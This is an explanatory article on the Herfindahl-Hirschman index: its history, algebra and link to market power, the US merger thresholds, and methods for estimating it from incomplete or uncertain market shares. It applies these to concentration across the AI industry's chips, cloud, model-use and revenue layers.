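# Measuring market concentration in AI: the Herfindahl-Hirschman index applied to model use, revenue, computing power and capability

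## What the Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, with shares expressed in per cent. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100 squared), for a market with a single firm. Economists use it in research on competition, and the US antitrust agencies use it to identify mergers that may reduce competition.

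Researchers have more recently begun to apply the index to artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, and they depend on a few suppliers of chips and data centres. How concentrated this industry is may affect what customers pay, how hard developers race each other, and how much political influence a few of them could gather. The published figures differ by a factor of ten. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an index near 500 for the organisations that release frontier models (models at or near the best capability of the day), and above 5,000 when the same kind of model is grouped by the developer's country. For the use of models, Akimitsu's figure is about 1,150. The formula is the same each time, but the figures differ in whose shares are counted and what they are shares of.

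### The calculation

An invented market of five firms shows the steps.

| Firm | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 25 | 625 |
| C | 15 | 225 |
| D | 12 | 144 |
| E | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 2,658 |

The HHI is 2,658. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. Firm A has 40% of sales but accounts for 60% of the index, while firm E has 8% of sales and accounts for about 2%.

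Some authors write the shares as fractions, so that 40% becomes 0.4. The same market then scores 0.2658 on a scale from 0 to 1. This version of the index is usually written as H, and it makes formulas easier to read. Multiplying H by 10,000 gives the HHI.

An HHI of 2,658 is hard for most people to interpret, so economists often convert it into an effective number of firms by dividing 10,000 by the HHI. Here the result is about 3.8, so by this measure the five unequal firms are as concentrated as 3.8 firms of equal size would be.

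### Where the index came from

The economist Albert Hirschman devised the index for his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* to measure how heavily a country's imports and exports depended on a few partners. His concern was political, because a large country can steer commerce toward smaller partners and later exploit the dependence this creates. Shares of a nation's trade were therefore the first that anyone squared and summed to measure concentration.

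Economists already had the Gini coefficient for measuring income inequality, but Hirschman thought it unsuitable for measuring concentration in the sense of "control by the few", because that depends on the number of firms as well as their inequality. A few producers can control an industry because they are much bigger than the others or because there are no others. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post on the index's history, sets out his reasoning with long quotations.

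Orris Herfindahl arrived at nearly the same formula as Hirschman in a 1950 doctoral dissertation on the US steel industry. Hirschman had taken the square root of the sum of squared shares. Herfindahl did not, and his version is the one used today. The economist Gideon Rosenbluth credited Herfindahl alone in a 1955 survey of concentration measures, and in 1961 he acknowledged that he had started the error. Other writers called it a Gini index. Hirschman complained in a 1964 note that his index was named after either Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it.

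In 1969, M. A. Adelman proposed converting the index into an effective number of firms. This puts very different markets on one scale, which lets Akimitsu compare chip packaging with cloud computing.

In 2019, Paolo Adajar, Ernst Berndt and Rena Conti examined why the index squares market shares rather than weighting them some other way. They pointed out that ecologists use the same sum, called the Simpson index, to measure the chance that two organisms drawn at random belong to the same species. Likewise, in the five-firm market above, two sales picked at random have a 26.6% chance of having gone to the same firm. This gives the squares a definite meaning, but one that has little to do with prices, and the three economists called the index's links to market power "ambiguous". They also did not find that squaring is the only defensible choice. Rosenbluth's measure, which weights firms by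 their rank in size, does about as well on formal criteria, and the choice between the two depends on how much weight one wants large firms to have.

### Few firms or unequal firms

The HHI mixes the two things that Hirschman wanted to capture, and a short piece of algebra separates them. Write the shares as fractions s₁ to sₙ, where n is the number of firms. They add up to 1, so the average share is 1/n. The variance of the shares, which measures how unequal they are, is the average of the squared shares minus the square of the average share:

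Var(s) = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/n − 1/n²

The sum in brackets is H. Multiply both sides by n and rearrange:

H = 1/n + n × Var(s)

The term 1/n depends only on the number of firms. The term n × Var(s) is zero when all firms have equal shares and grows as the shares become more unequal. In the five-firm market the variance is 0.01316, so H = 0.2 + 0.0658 = 0.2658, or 2,658 points. Of these, 2,000 come from the number of firms and 658 from their unequal sizes.

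It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this split. If a hundred start-ups enter with almost no sales, the 1/n term drops from 0.2 to under 0.01, the inequality term rises by nearly as much, and H hardly changes. That stability is desirable, since firms with almost no sales ought to make almost no difference to the index. But the part of H attributed to the small number of firms depends on whether the data include the start-ups.

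Some authors publish a normalised index, (H − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n), where H is the ordinary HHI and n is the number of firms. It removes the effect of the number of firms and measures only how unequal their shares are, so any market of two or more equal firms scores zero. A reader who mistakes it for an ordinary HHI will think a market split equally between two firms is unconcentrated.

Very different markets can have the same HHI. Take four firms with 25% each: the index is 4 × 625 = 2,500. Now take one firm with half the market and 500 rivals with 0.1% each. The big firm contributes 50² = 2,500 and the rivals together contribute 5, for a total of 2,505. With smaller and more numerous rivals the extra 5 points would shrink toward nothing. Some other measures for the same two markets, worked from those shares:

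| | Four equal firms | One firm with half, 500 tiny rivals |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,505 |
| Effective number of firms | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Points from the number of firms (1/n) | 2,500 | 20 |
| Points from inequality | 0 | 2,485 |
| Largest share | 25% | 50% |
| Four-firm ratio (CR4) | 100% | 50.3% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.50 |

An effective number of four exactly describes the market of four equal firms, but in the market with a dominant firm it doesn't correspond to any particular group of four. Because both markets score 2,500, anyone who reports that score for part of the AI industry should also report the largest share, which distinguishes the two cases.

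### Four-firm ratios and the Gini coefficient

The four-firm ratio, or CR4, adds up the shares of the four largest firms. It was the usual measure in the United States until 1982, when new federal merger guidelines made the HHI the standard, according to Econlib's *Industrial Concentration*. CR4 is appealing because it is easy to understand and requires only four shares and the size of the market.

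The weakness of the four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) is that it ignores how the top four firms divide their total share. Conversable Economist gives the example of a market where one firm has 50%, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. The CR4 is 80% and the HHI is 2,820. If the top four have 20% each instead and the small firms' shares stay the same, the CR4 is still 80%, but the HHI falls to 1,620 because no firm has half the market any more.

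The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every firm has the same share, to nearly 1, when one firm among many has almost everything. It doesn't measure how few firms there are, so two equal firms score 0, as do a hundred equal firms. In the table above, the market of four equal firms is about twice as concentrated as the market with a dominant firm by CR4, less concentrated by the Gini coefficient, and equally concentrated by the HHI. None of these results is an error. Someone who fears that a few firms will collude might reasonably prefer the CR4 ordering, though perhaps not if their concern is a single dominant company.

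Antitrust scholars have mostly favored the HHI, though without much enthusiasm. *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice*, a study funded by the Federal Trade Commission, quotes Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner's view that the HHI "seems superior in most respects" to the concentration ratio, although both have deficiencies.

One drawback of the HHI is that it requires every firm's share, though how much this matters depends on how small the missing firms are. Econlib describes an industry of ten firms with 25, 15, 12, 10, 10, 8, 7, 5, 5 and 3% of sales, which gives an HHI of 1,366. The six smallest firms have 38% of sales but contribute only 272 points, so leaving them out would lower the index by about a fifth. Sources on AI often group small developers together as "others". This may cause only a small error in the HHI, but the error can be larger if the group has a large combined share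 or includes a big firm.

### From shares to prices

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing too many customers. The HHI's connection to market power comes from a model that the French economist Antoine Cournot published in 1838, in which a few firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce.

Let Q be the total quantity sold and P(Q) the price at which buyers will take that quantity. Firm i produces qᵢ, and making one more unit costs it cᵢ, its marginal cost. If the firm sells one more unit, it receives the price P. But the extra unit also pushes the market price down slightly, by an amount that economists write as P′(Q), a negative number, and the firm loses that much on everything else it sells. It therefore expands until the gain from one more unit just covers the cost:

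P + P′(Q) × qᵢ = cᵢ

Move cᵢ to the left, P′(Q) × qᵢ to the right, and divide by P:

(P − cᵢ)/P = −P′(Q) × qᵢ/P

The left side is the firm's price margin, the fraction of the price that exceeds marginal cost. Economists call it the Lerner index, after Abba Lerner, who formalised it in 1934. To simplify the right side, use the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. By that definition −P′(Q) × Q/P equals 1/ε. Since qᵢ is the firm's share times Q, the right side becomes sᵢ/ε:

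(P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ/ε

So a firm with a larger share has a larger margin, because it has more to lose from flooding the market and holds back more. To get the average margin in the market, weight each firm's margin by its share and add them up. Each term is then sᵢ × sᵢ/ε, and the sum of squares appears:

share-weighted average margin = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/ε = H/ε

With H = 0.25 and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 0.25/2 = 12.5% of the price.

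Both markets that score 2,500 have this average margin, but the margins of their individual firms differ. Four equal firms each have a margin of 12.5%, so at a price of $100 each has a marginal cost of $87.50. If one firm has half the market and its rivals are tiny, its margin is 0.5/2 = 25% and its marginal cost is $75, while the rivals have marginal costs of almost $100 and margins of almost zero. In the model, the large firm is dominant because its costs are lower. This cost advantage produces both the high concentration and the high margins, and breaking up the firm could mean losing the low-cost production. Carl Shapiro, whose 2019 article Akimitsu summarises, makes the more general point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers.

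The result also rests on quite strong assumptions:

- All firms sell an identical product at a single price.
- Each firm chooses its quantity once, taking the others' quantities as given, and the firms do not coordinate.
- The number of firms is fixed, so that high prices do not attract new ones.
- Buyers are too small to bargain.

Markets with the same HHI can have very different margins, depending on how the firms behave. The four equal firms have an HHI of 2,500. If their costs are equal and demand has an elasticity (ε) of 2 at every price, Cournot's model gives a margin of 12.5%. If they instead compete by undercutting each other's prices, and any of them could serve the whole market, the price falls to marginal cost and the margin is zero. If they collude and act as one monopolist, the margin is 1/ε, or 50%. Finding out whether AI developers behave at all like Cournot's firms requires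 evidence about their prices and costs.

The margin also differs from profit because it compares the price only with the cost of one more unit, leaving out what the firm spent before it could sell anything. A company that has paid for years of research can earn a high margin on each sale and still make a heavy loss.

### The US merger thresholds

The usual cut-offs for calling a market "highly concentrated" come from the merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and, in later versions, the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies use these guidelines to explain how they will judge proposed mergers, and they have changed the cut-off twice.

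| Guidelines | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated | Rise in HHI that counts heavily against a merger in a highly concentrated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1,000 to 1,800 | above 1,800 | 100 |
| 2010 | 1,500 to 2,500 | above 2,500 | more than 200 |
| 2023 | none stated | above 1,800 | more than 100 |

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the chapter on concentration in the 2023 guidelines, gives the 1982 and 2023 figures. *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the 2010 bands. The agencies kept the original thresholds through the revisions of the 1990s, raised them in 2010, and restored them in 2023 because they judged that the older thresholds better matched the case law and the risk to competition. A market with five equal firms, which scores 2,000, was therefore classed as highly concentrated until 2010, moderately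 concentrated from 2010 to 2023, and highly concentrated since then, solely because the thresholds changed. Articles on AI that still use the 2,500 mark are applying the 2010 guidelines.

US antitrust agencies assess a merger using both the HHI after the merger and the change in the HHI. If firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the sum, so the HHI rises by 2ab. In the Department of Justice's example, a firm with 20% of the market buys one with 5%, which adds 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and results in either an HHI above 1,800 or a merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies then have to rebut the presumption. The 30% figure goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*.

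The two markets at 2,500 also differ under this test. If any two of the four equal firms merged, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points, far over the limit. If the firm with half the market bought one of its tiny rivals, the index would rise by only 2 × 50 × 0.1 = 10 points, so the firm could buy many of them one at a time without triggering the presumption.

A high HHI is not illegal by itself. A company that reaches 60% of a market by making a better product pushes the index above 3,600, but the merger guidelines do not cover growth without a merger. The guidelines also assume a market in the antitrust sense, meaning a set of products that customers would switch between if one became more expensive. Many of the shares that researchers compute for AI, such as shares of the number of models released, are not shares of such a market, so the 1,800 threshold is at most a familiar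 reference point for them. Where shares are hard to measure, the agencies can count significant competitors instead of computing an HHI. This option could be useful for AI, where many of the shares are estimates.

The guidelines do not bind courts either. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, said it was not yet clear whether judges would follow the agencies in treating market structure as important in its own right.

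The Biden administration issued the 2023 merger guidelines, and the next administration kept them. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in a memorandum that they "are in effect" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain*, 2025). The Justice Department told its staff to keep using them until further notice (Fortes, *US FTC, DOJ will continue to use 2023 merger guidelines in investigations*, 2025).

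By early December 2026 the agencies had announced no replacement for these thresholds, so 1,800 and 100 remain the numbers to use. Akimitsu still took 1,800 as the current line in August. *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the new guidelines the agencies said they were planning in February concern collaborations between competitors. The Justice Department's changes to merger review in July included a new model agreement on timing, described in Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*, but did not change the thresholds.

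### One index for each layer of AI

The AI industry is a chain of markets. Chip companies design and make processors, and cloud companies put them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train and run AI models, and application companies build products on top, such as coding assistants or customer-service bots. Each layer needs its own index, because market shares are only meaningful among firms that a customer could choose between, and a developer that needs chips cannot buy a chatbot instead. Pooling the layers can hide concentration. If each of the four layers had a single monopolist, and the four monopolists had equal revenue, the pooled HHI would be 2,500, the same as for four equal-sized firms competing in a single market, even though the HHI within each layer would be 10,000. Actual concentration differs widely between layers. Akimitsu puts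 cloud infrastructure at 1,410 and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, at 8,100. Some companies also operate in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains its own models and sells applications that use them, and its share of any one of these markets is a poor predictor of its share of the others.

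## Calculating the index when shares are missing or uncertain

Calculating an HHI is easy with every firm's share, but researchers studying AI rarely have them all. They tend to have good figures for a few large companies, rough estimates for some others and one combined total for the rest. The resulting errors can push the index up or down, and simple arithmetic often shows in which direction and roughly by how much. The numbers below are invented except where a source appears.

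### Firms reported only as "others"

Suppose a source gives three firms shares of 40, 25 and 15%, and reports the remaining 20% (the residual) only as "others". The three named firms contribute 1,600 + 625 + 225 = 2,450 points. The residual adds almost nothing if it consists of many tiny firms, so the HHI is at least 2,450.

The maximum depends on how big an unreported firm could be. If the source named the three largest firms, no other firm has more than 15%. Squaring gives larger shares disproportionate weight, so the index is highest when the residual consists of as few firms as possible, here one with 15% and one with 5%. They add 225 + 25 = 250 points, for a maximum of 2,700. The HHI is therefore certain to be between 2,450 and 2,700, even though the firms serving a fifth of this market are unknown.

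Extra information can move either limit. If there are exactly four unreported firms, the index is lowest when each has 5%, so the minimum rises to 2,550. If the three reported firms are not the three largest, a single unreported firm could have the whole 20%, and the maximum rises to 2,850.

In *Interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index under incomplete market information*, Naldi and Flamini (2014) derived these limits for any number of known shares and found that the interval stays quite narrow even when 30% of the market is unknown. It stays narrow because no unreported firm is bigger than the smallest named one, so the residual can add at most its size times the smallest named share. In the example, that is 20 × 15 = 300 points, compared with an exact maximum of 250.

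The size of the smallest named firm therefore matters as much as the size of the residual. *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2014), a companion paper by the same two researchers, applied the limits to real industries using only the top four shares. The top four smartphone manufacturers had 30.3, 19.1, 4.0 and 3.8% of the market. The division of the other 43% was unknown, but the HHI had to be between 1,313 and 1,473 because no unreported manufacturer could have more than 3.8%. The top four US book publishers in 1996 had 12.3, 9.2, 8.6 and 6.7%, which gave an interval of 355 to 767.

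Akimitsu always reports the minimum. He keeps the residual in the market total, so that it still dilutes the named firms' shares, but he does not square it. His index for the use of AI models, 1,149 before rounding, is therefore a lower bound. This convention is sensible if readers remember that it is a convention, and the alternatives are worse. Squaring the residual as if it were one company gives 2,850 in the example, which is higher than the index can be if the named firms are the largest. Leaving the residual out of the total is worse still, because it inflates the named shares to 50, 31.25 and 18.75% and the index to 3,828.

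A lower bound can distort comparisons over time, though. If the source starts to name the firms with 15% and 5%, the reported index rises from 2,450 to 2,700 even though the market has not changed.

Some economists have tried to produce a single best figure instead of two limits. Nauenberg, Basu and Chand (1997), in *Hirschman-Herfindahl index determination under incomplete information*, used combinatorics to derive a formula for the residual's contribution. *Simulation of a Hirschman-Herfindahl index without complete market share information* (2004) describes a statistical method for health-care markets, where survey respondents can often recall only the largest three or four firms. Any single figure depends on an assumption about how the unreported firms divide the residual. It's hard to see what would justify such an assumption in an industry as new as AI, so the two limits seem safer.

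### Firms missing from the total

A residual at least counts towards the size of the market, but sometimes a source misses a company altogether. For example, a source that counts only sales misses a company that uses its AI models only inside its own products. The shares of all the other companies are then too high.

Let u be the missing firm's true share of the whole market, written as a fraction. The firms in the data together have 1 − u of the market, so each one's true share is its measured share multiplied by (1 − u). Squaring and adding gives

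true H = (1 − u)² × measured H + u²

The first term is smaller than the measured H because the known firms' true market shares are smaller than their measured shares. The second term is the missing firm's contribution. Whether the true index is higher or lower than the measured H depends on how large the missing firm is.

A source might show five firms with 20% each, for an HHI of 2,000, but miss half the market. Each firm's true share is then 10%, and the five together contribute 500 points. If one company holds the missing half, it adds 50² = 2,500 points and the true HHI is 3,000. If the missing half is split among 500 companies with 0.1% each, they add only 5 points in total and the true HHI is 505. The published figure is a third too low in the first case and about four times the true value in the second.

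The measured index H equals the true index when a single missing firm has a market share of u = 2H/(1 + H). For the five firms, this share is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The measured index is too high if the missing firm's share is smaller than that, and too low if it is larger.

The formula also helps to test how much a missing company could change a result. Suppose the measured HHI is 1,150, about what Akimitsu finds for the use of AI models. One missing company would need about 37% of the whole market to raise the true HHI to the 1,800 threshold. If it had less than about 21%, the true HHI would be below 1,150.

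In *Market Definition*, Koh (2024), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, gives examples of both effects. The first has eight firms with sales of 15, 15, 10, 10, 10, 9, 6 and 3. Leaving out the three smallest raises the HHI from 1,439 to 2,083, enough for the market to count as "highly concentrated". The second has three firms with sales of 98, 1 and 1. Leaving out the largest lowers the HHI from 9,606 to 5,000.

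### Random errors push the index up

Even when no firm is missing, the shares are often estimates. Overestimates and underestimates that cancel out in the shares don't cancel out once the shares are squared. Suppose a firm has 20% of a market, and one analyst puts its share at 15% and another at 25%. Their estimates average 20%, but the squares of those estimates, 225 and 625, average 425, which is more than 400, the square of the true share.

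In general, let a firm's estimated share be its true share s plus an error e that averages zero. Then

average of (s + e)² = s² + 2s × (average of e) + average of e² = s² + Var(e)

The middle term disappears because the errors average zero. The last term is the variance of the error, which is never negative. The estimated HHI is therefore too high, on average, by the sum of the error variances across all firms. If five firms each have a 20% share and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the excess is 5 × 25 = 125 points, so the estimated HHI averages 2,125 instead of 2,000.

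Five such estimates will rarely add up to 100%, so most analysts would rescale them to that total. This removes any error common to all the firms. If the errors are independent, rescaling reduces the excess from 125 points to about 100.

This bias holds on average, so any one estimate of the index can still be too low, for instance because it understates the market leader's share. The bias is mild when a few big firms dominate and more serious in fragmented markets. Fifty firms with 2% each have an HHI of 200. Errors of 1 percentage point per firm add another 50 before rescaling, which makes the market look a quarter more concentrated than it is.

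Surveys have the same problem, and ecologists solved it long ago for the Simpson index, their name for the same sum. Imagine that 100 randomly chosen customers name their main AI provider, and that the five providers get 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 answers. Squaring these as if they were true shares gives 2,658. The index is the chance that two random draws match, and this calculation in effect lets an analyst draw the same customer twice, who naturally matches every time. The statistician Edward Simpson's correction, from 1949, counts only pairs of different customers. If nᵢ customers name provider i and N is the size of the sample, the estimate is

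H = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

Here that is 2,558/9,900, or 2,584 points. Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, warns that the uncorrected calculation is "severely biased in small samples". With 100 customers the bias is 74 points, much smaller than the standard error of about 250 points that Simpson's formula gives for these five shares. With a survey of that size, one could not distinguish an HHI of 2,400 from one of 2,700.

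### Turning uncertain shares into an interval

When several shares are uncertain at once, the usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates a result many times with randomly varied inputs. The standard guide for scientific measurement is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Applied to the HHI, the method goes like this:

1. For each firm, write down a range of plausible sales figures and how likely each is.
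2. Draw one figure per firm at random.
3. Divide each figure by the total of all of them to get shares, and calculate the HHI.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Report the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the results.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because shares must add up to 100%, so if one firm's share is too high, at least one other firm's is too low. If two firms have estimated shares of 60% and 40%, give or take 5 percentage points, the HHI is 5,200. If the first firm really has 65%, the second has 35% and the HHI is 5,450. If the split is really 55% to 45%, the HHI is 5,050. But if an analyst varies the two shares separately, some draws will pair 65% with 45%, which adds up to 110% of the market and gives an HHI of 6,250. Others will pair 55% with 35% and give 4,250, which is impossible because the HHI for two firms is at least 5,000. The resulting interval is far too wide.

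Drawing sales figures and then dividing by the total avoids this. It also correctly handles errors that all firms share, since the shares stay the same if every sales figure is 20% too high.

Sometimes an analyst has only shares to work with. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (2022) explains that normal distributions don't suit quantities that must add up to a fixed total. The best-known alternative is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1. Catalani notes in *Sampling from a couple of positively correlated beta variates* that these shares are negatively correlated, so when one is above its average, the others tend to be below theirs. This is wrong for two companies whose figures rest on the same doubtful assumption and are probably both too high.

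A correctly built simulation can still give a misleading interval. Suppose the data show five firms with 20% each. The analyst adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, adjusted to sum to zero. The simulated HHI then averages 2,100, and 90% of the results fall between about 2,020 and 2,240. If the five firms are in fact equal, the true value of 2,000 lies outside this interval, because every departure from equality raises the index.

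Measured shares already contain noise, and the simulation adds the same amount again. If the true index is 2,000 and noise raises the measured index to 2,100 on average, simulating around the measurements raises it to 2,200. An analyst whose central figures are raw measurements should therefore correct them for noise first. But an analyst who knows nothing about five firms may guess 20% for each, which gives an index of 2,000. The true shares are almost certainly less equal than these guesses, so a simulated index above 2,000 is right.

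Intervals of this kind don't account for errors left out of the simulation, such as a missing firm. Akimitsu uses a simpler method, giving every figure one of four labels, from "measured" for an official count down to "proxy" for a substitute, such as cloud companies' revenue used in place of their installed computing capacity. Readers can use the labels to see which figures are less reliable, but not to estimate how far off they might be.

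### The length of the period

An HHI also depends on the period over which sales are counted. Suppose one firm makes every sale in January, another makes every sale in February, and they continue to alternate. The HHI is 10,000 in each month. If each firm makes half the year's sales, the HHI for the year is 5,000.

The index for a longer period is never higher than the sales-weighted average of the indexes for the shorter periods within it. This is because, as with random errors, the average of a firm's squared monthly shares exceeds the square of its average share by the variance of its monthly shares. The gap between the average monthly index and the yearly index therefore measures how much firms' shares vary during the year.

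Both figures are valid. The monthly index better describes the market for customers who can't wait a month, since they face a monopolist each time they buy, but the yearly index better reflects that neither firm can keep its position. A reader who sees only the monthly 10,000 wouldn't know that the leader loses all its customers every month. Reporting the index for both a short and a long period is therefore useful in an industry where a new model can quickly take customers from an old one.

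Combining figures from different dates causes larger errors. Two AI companies might have equal revenue that doubles every six months. If one company's latest published figure is $50 million, from March, and the other's is $100 million, from September, their shares appear to be 33% and 67%, and the HHI comes out at 5,556 instead of 5,000.

### Where the market ends

All these calculations depend on first deciding which products belong in the market. That decision can matter more than any error in the shares. Jeff Bezos told Congress in 2020 that Amazon had less than 1% of the $25 trillion global retail market, a statement Edward Snyder cites in his 2024 teaching note on the index. Measured that way, Amazon adds less than one point to the HHI. Its share of online sales in the United States would add far more.

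Competition authorities usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They start with a narrow group of products, such as AI coding assistants, and ask whether a single company controlling all of them would make more money by raising the price slightly, typically by 5%, and keeping it there. If too many customers would leave for the increase to be profitable, the group is too narrow, so the authorities add the products those customers would switch to and repeat the test. The market is the first group for which the price increase would be profitable.

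The margin determines how many customers a firm can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable. Suppose the price is $100 and the marginal cost is $40, so each sale earns $60 above cost. A 5% price rise increases this to $65, so the rise is profitable if sales fall by less than 5/65, or 7.7%.

The test works poorly for free products, as many chatbots are for most of their users, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. An authority could ask instead whether users would leave if the product became slightly worse, but there is no agreed way to measure a 5% drop in quality. The test can also fail for very cheap products. If a customer spends a few cents a day on a model, a 5% increase may be too small to notice, so customers stay and the test can treat each product as a separate market.

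Free products also make shares harder to calculate once the market boundary is set. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of tracking in mobile apps, notes that researchers on free digital services typically count users instead of revenue. In AI, counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week as to someone who keeps a team of coding agents running all day.

Koh shows how much a single choice of market boundary can matter. He recalculated the HHI for the 2015 merger of the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, using 2009 sales in Washington State. With every kind of grocery store included, the merged market scored 1,576, below today's threshold of 1,800. Excluding warehouse clubs such as Costco alone raised the score above the threshold. Excluding shops like Whole Foods or discount grocers made little difference, and excluding all three kinds gave 2,152.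 Whether the merger would be presumed illegal under today's guidelines therefore depended on whether shoppers see warehouse clubs as an alternative to supermarkets. Koh's method of trying every plausible boundary and checking which choices change the conclusion would suit AI well.

Different market boundaries can even give opposite trends. Akimitsu cites work by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in the United States rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 while it fell locally. If 100 equal towns each have their own monopoly shop, the local HHI is 10,000 and the national HHI is 100. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half of each town's sales, the local index falls to 5,000 while the national index rises to 2,525. Shoppers have more choice, but one company now has half the country's sales. Something similar could happen if one general-purpose AI model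 entered a hundred specialised software markets.

Akimitsu argues that the boundary is settled for the layers he measures, because each is an unavoidable step in building an AI system. This is convincing for the machines that print advanced chips, which have no ready substitute, but less so for model use, because a customer might switch to a smaller model, run an open-weight model on its own hardware or do a given task without AI.

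Some critics, including the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, whose work Koh discusses, would abandon market definition altogether. Kaplow argues that it is circular, because choosing a boundary sensibly requires first judging how much market power the firms have, which is what the boundary is supposed to help measure. Defenders reply that the practice is useful anyway, and US courts still require it in most cases. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that direct evidence of harm made a market definition unnecessary.

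Stefan Thomas, a law professor at Tübingen, reaches a similar view of AI from a more practical direction in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). He looked at four ways to measure a developer's share: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. Companies deploy models in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find. A download and a paid request to a hosted model, for instance, have no common unit. Normally a competition authority defines the market, then calculates shares, then assesses market power. Thomas argues that where shares cannot be measured fully, these steps merge into a single analysis of competition that looks at effects instead of relying on a share as a formal test. He also calls for more empirical research, especially surveys.

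This seems right for a single antitrust case. An authority that can show that customers have no alternative when a developer raises its price has little need for an HHI. Such evidence doesn't help much with tracking concentration over several years, which requires choosing a market boundary, keeping to it and accepting that some data will be missing.

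## Shares of AI use and revenue

The two published indices of language model use in 2026 differ widely. Akimitsu's is 1,149 for 20 July. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of the prices providers charge per token (a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model processes), gives 2,086 for the first quarter. The effective number of equal-sized firms is 8.7 by Akimitsu's index and 4.8 by Du's.

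Akimitsu's shares come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. The data cover about a dozen suppliers. The largest has 19% of the tokens, and no other reaches 16%.

Du's figure is the latest in a series that starts in early 2023:

| Quarter | HHI | Effective number of firms | Du's label | Label under the 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
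| 2023 Q1 | 4,558 | 2.2 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2024 Q1 | 3,215 | 3.1 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2024 Q3 | 2,650 | 3.8 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2025 Q1 | 2,290 | 4.4 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2026 Q1 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

The whole fall in the index comes from OpenAI, whose share dropped from 65% to 34%. Its squared share made up 4,225 of the 4,558 points in early 2023, and 1,156 of the 2,086 three years later. Its rivals' combined contribution rose from 333 points to 930 because some of them became large. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, went from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

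Du's label for the market changes from "highly concentrated" to "moderately concentrated" in 2025 because the study applies the 2,500 threshold from the 2010 merger guidelines. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. The fall in concentration gives that conclusion some support, but under the agencies' current threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated throughout.

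Most of the 937-point gap between Du's index and Akimitsu's comes from the leader's share. A firm with 34% adds 1,156 points and a firm with 19% adds 361, a difference of 795. In Akimitsu's data, all American developers together have about 33% of the tokens, slightly less than the share Du gives OpenAI alone.

The two sets of shares also differ in quality. Akimitsu's are based on token counts, though from a single platform. Du had no transaction volumes and used proxies instead. Du's datasets contain prices, training costs and release records, but Du doesn't explain how market shares follow from them. None of the robustness checks covers the index, so the exact figure of 2,086 doesn't deserve much weight.

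The decline in Du's series is easier to believe because a separate sample also shows concentration falling. Langfuse (2025), a company whose tools developers use to monitor their AI applications, put OpenAI's share at 82.7% in October 2024 and 55.3% in September 2025. Langfuse published no index, but its shares imply an index of about 6,900 to 7,000 at the start and 3,300 to 3,450 at the end. Both ranges are far above Du's figures for the same period.

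### What each kind of data counts

Every source of data on AI use misses some customers, and these omissions often bias the index in a predictable direction.

| Source of shares | What it counts | What it misses | Likely effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing platforms | Tokens that pass through one intermediary | Chatbot apps, direct contracts with developers, models on a company's own hardware | Too low, because customers loyal to one developer have little need for a router |
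| Downloads | Copies of open-weight models | All closed models, and any use after the download | Either direction, depending on who gets credit for repackaged models |
| Web visits | Visits to chatbot websites | Phone apps, requests sent by software, assistants inside other products | Probably too high for consumer use, because built-in assistants don't count |
| Business surveys | Companies' answers about the models they use or pay for | Consumers, and often the size of each company's spending | Unclear |
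| Reported revenue | Money that customers pay | Free use, in-house use, developers that publish no figure | Too high if only the leaders report |

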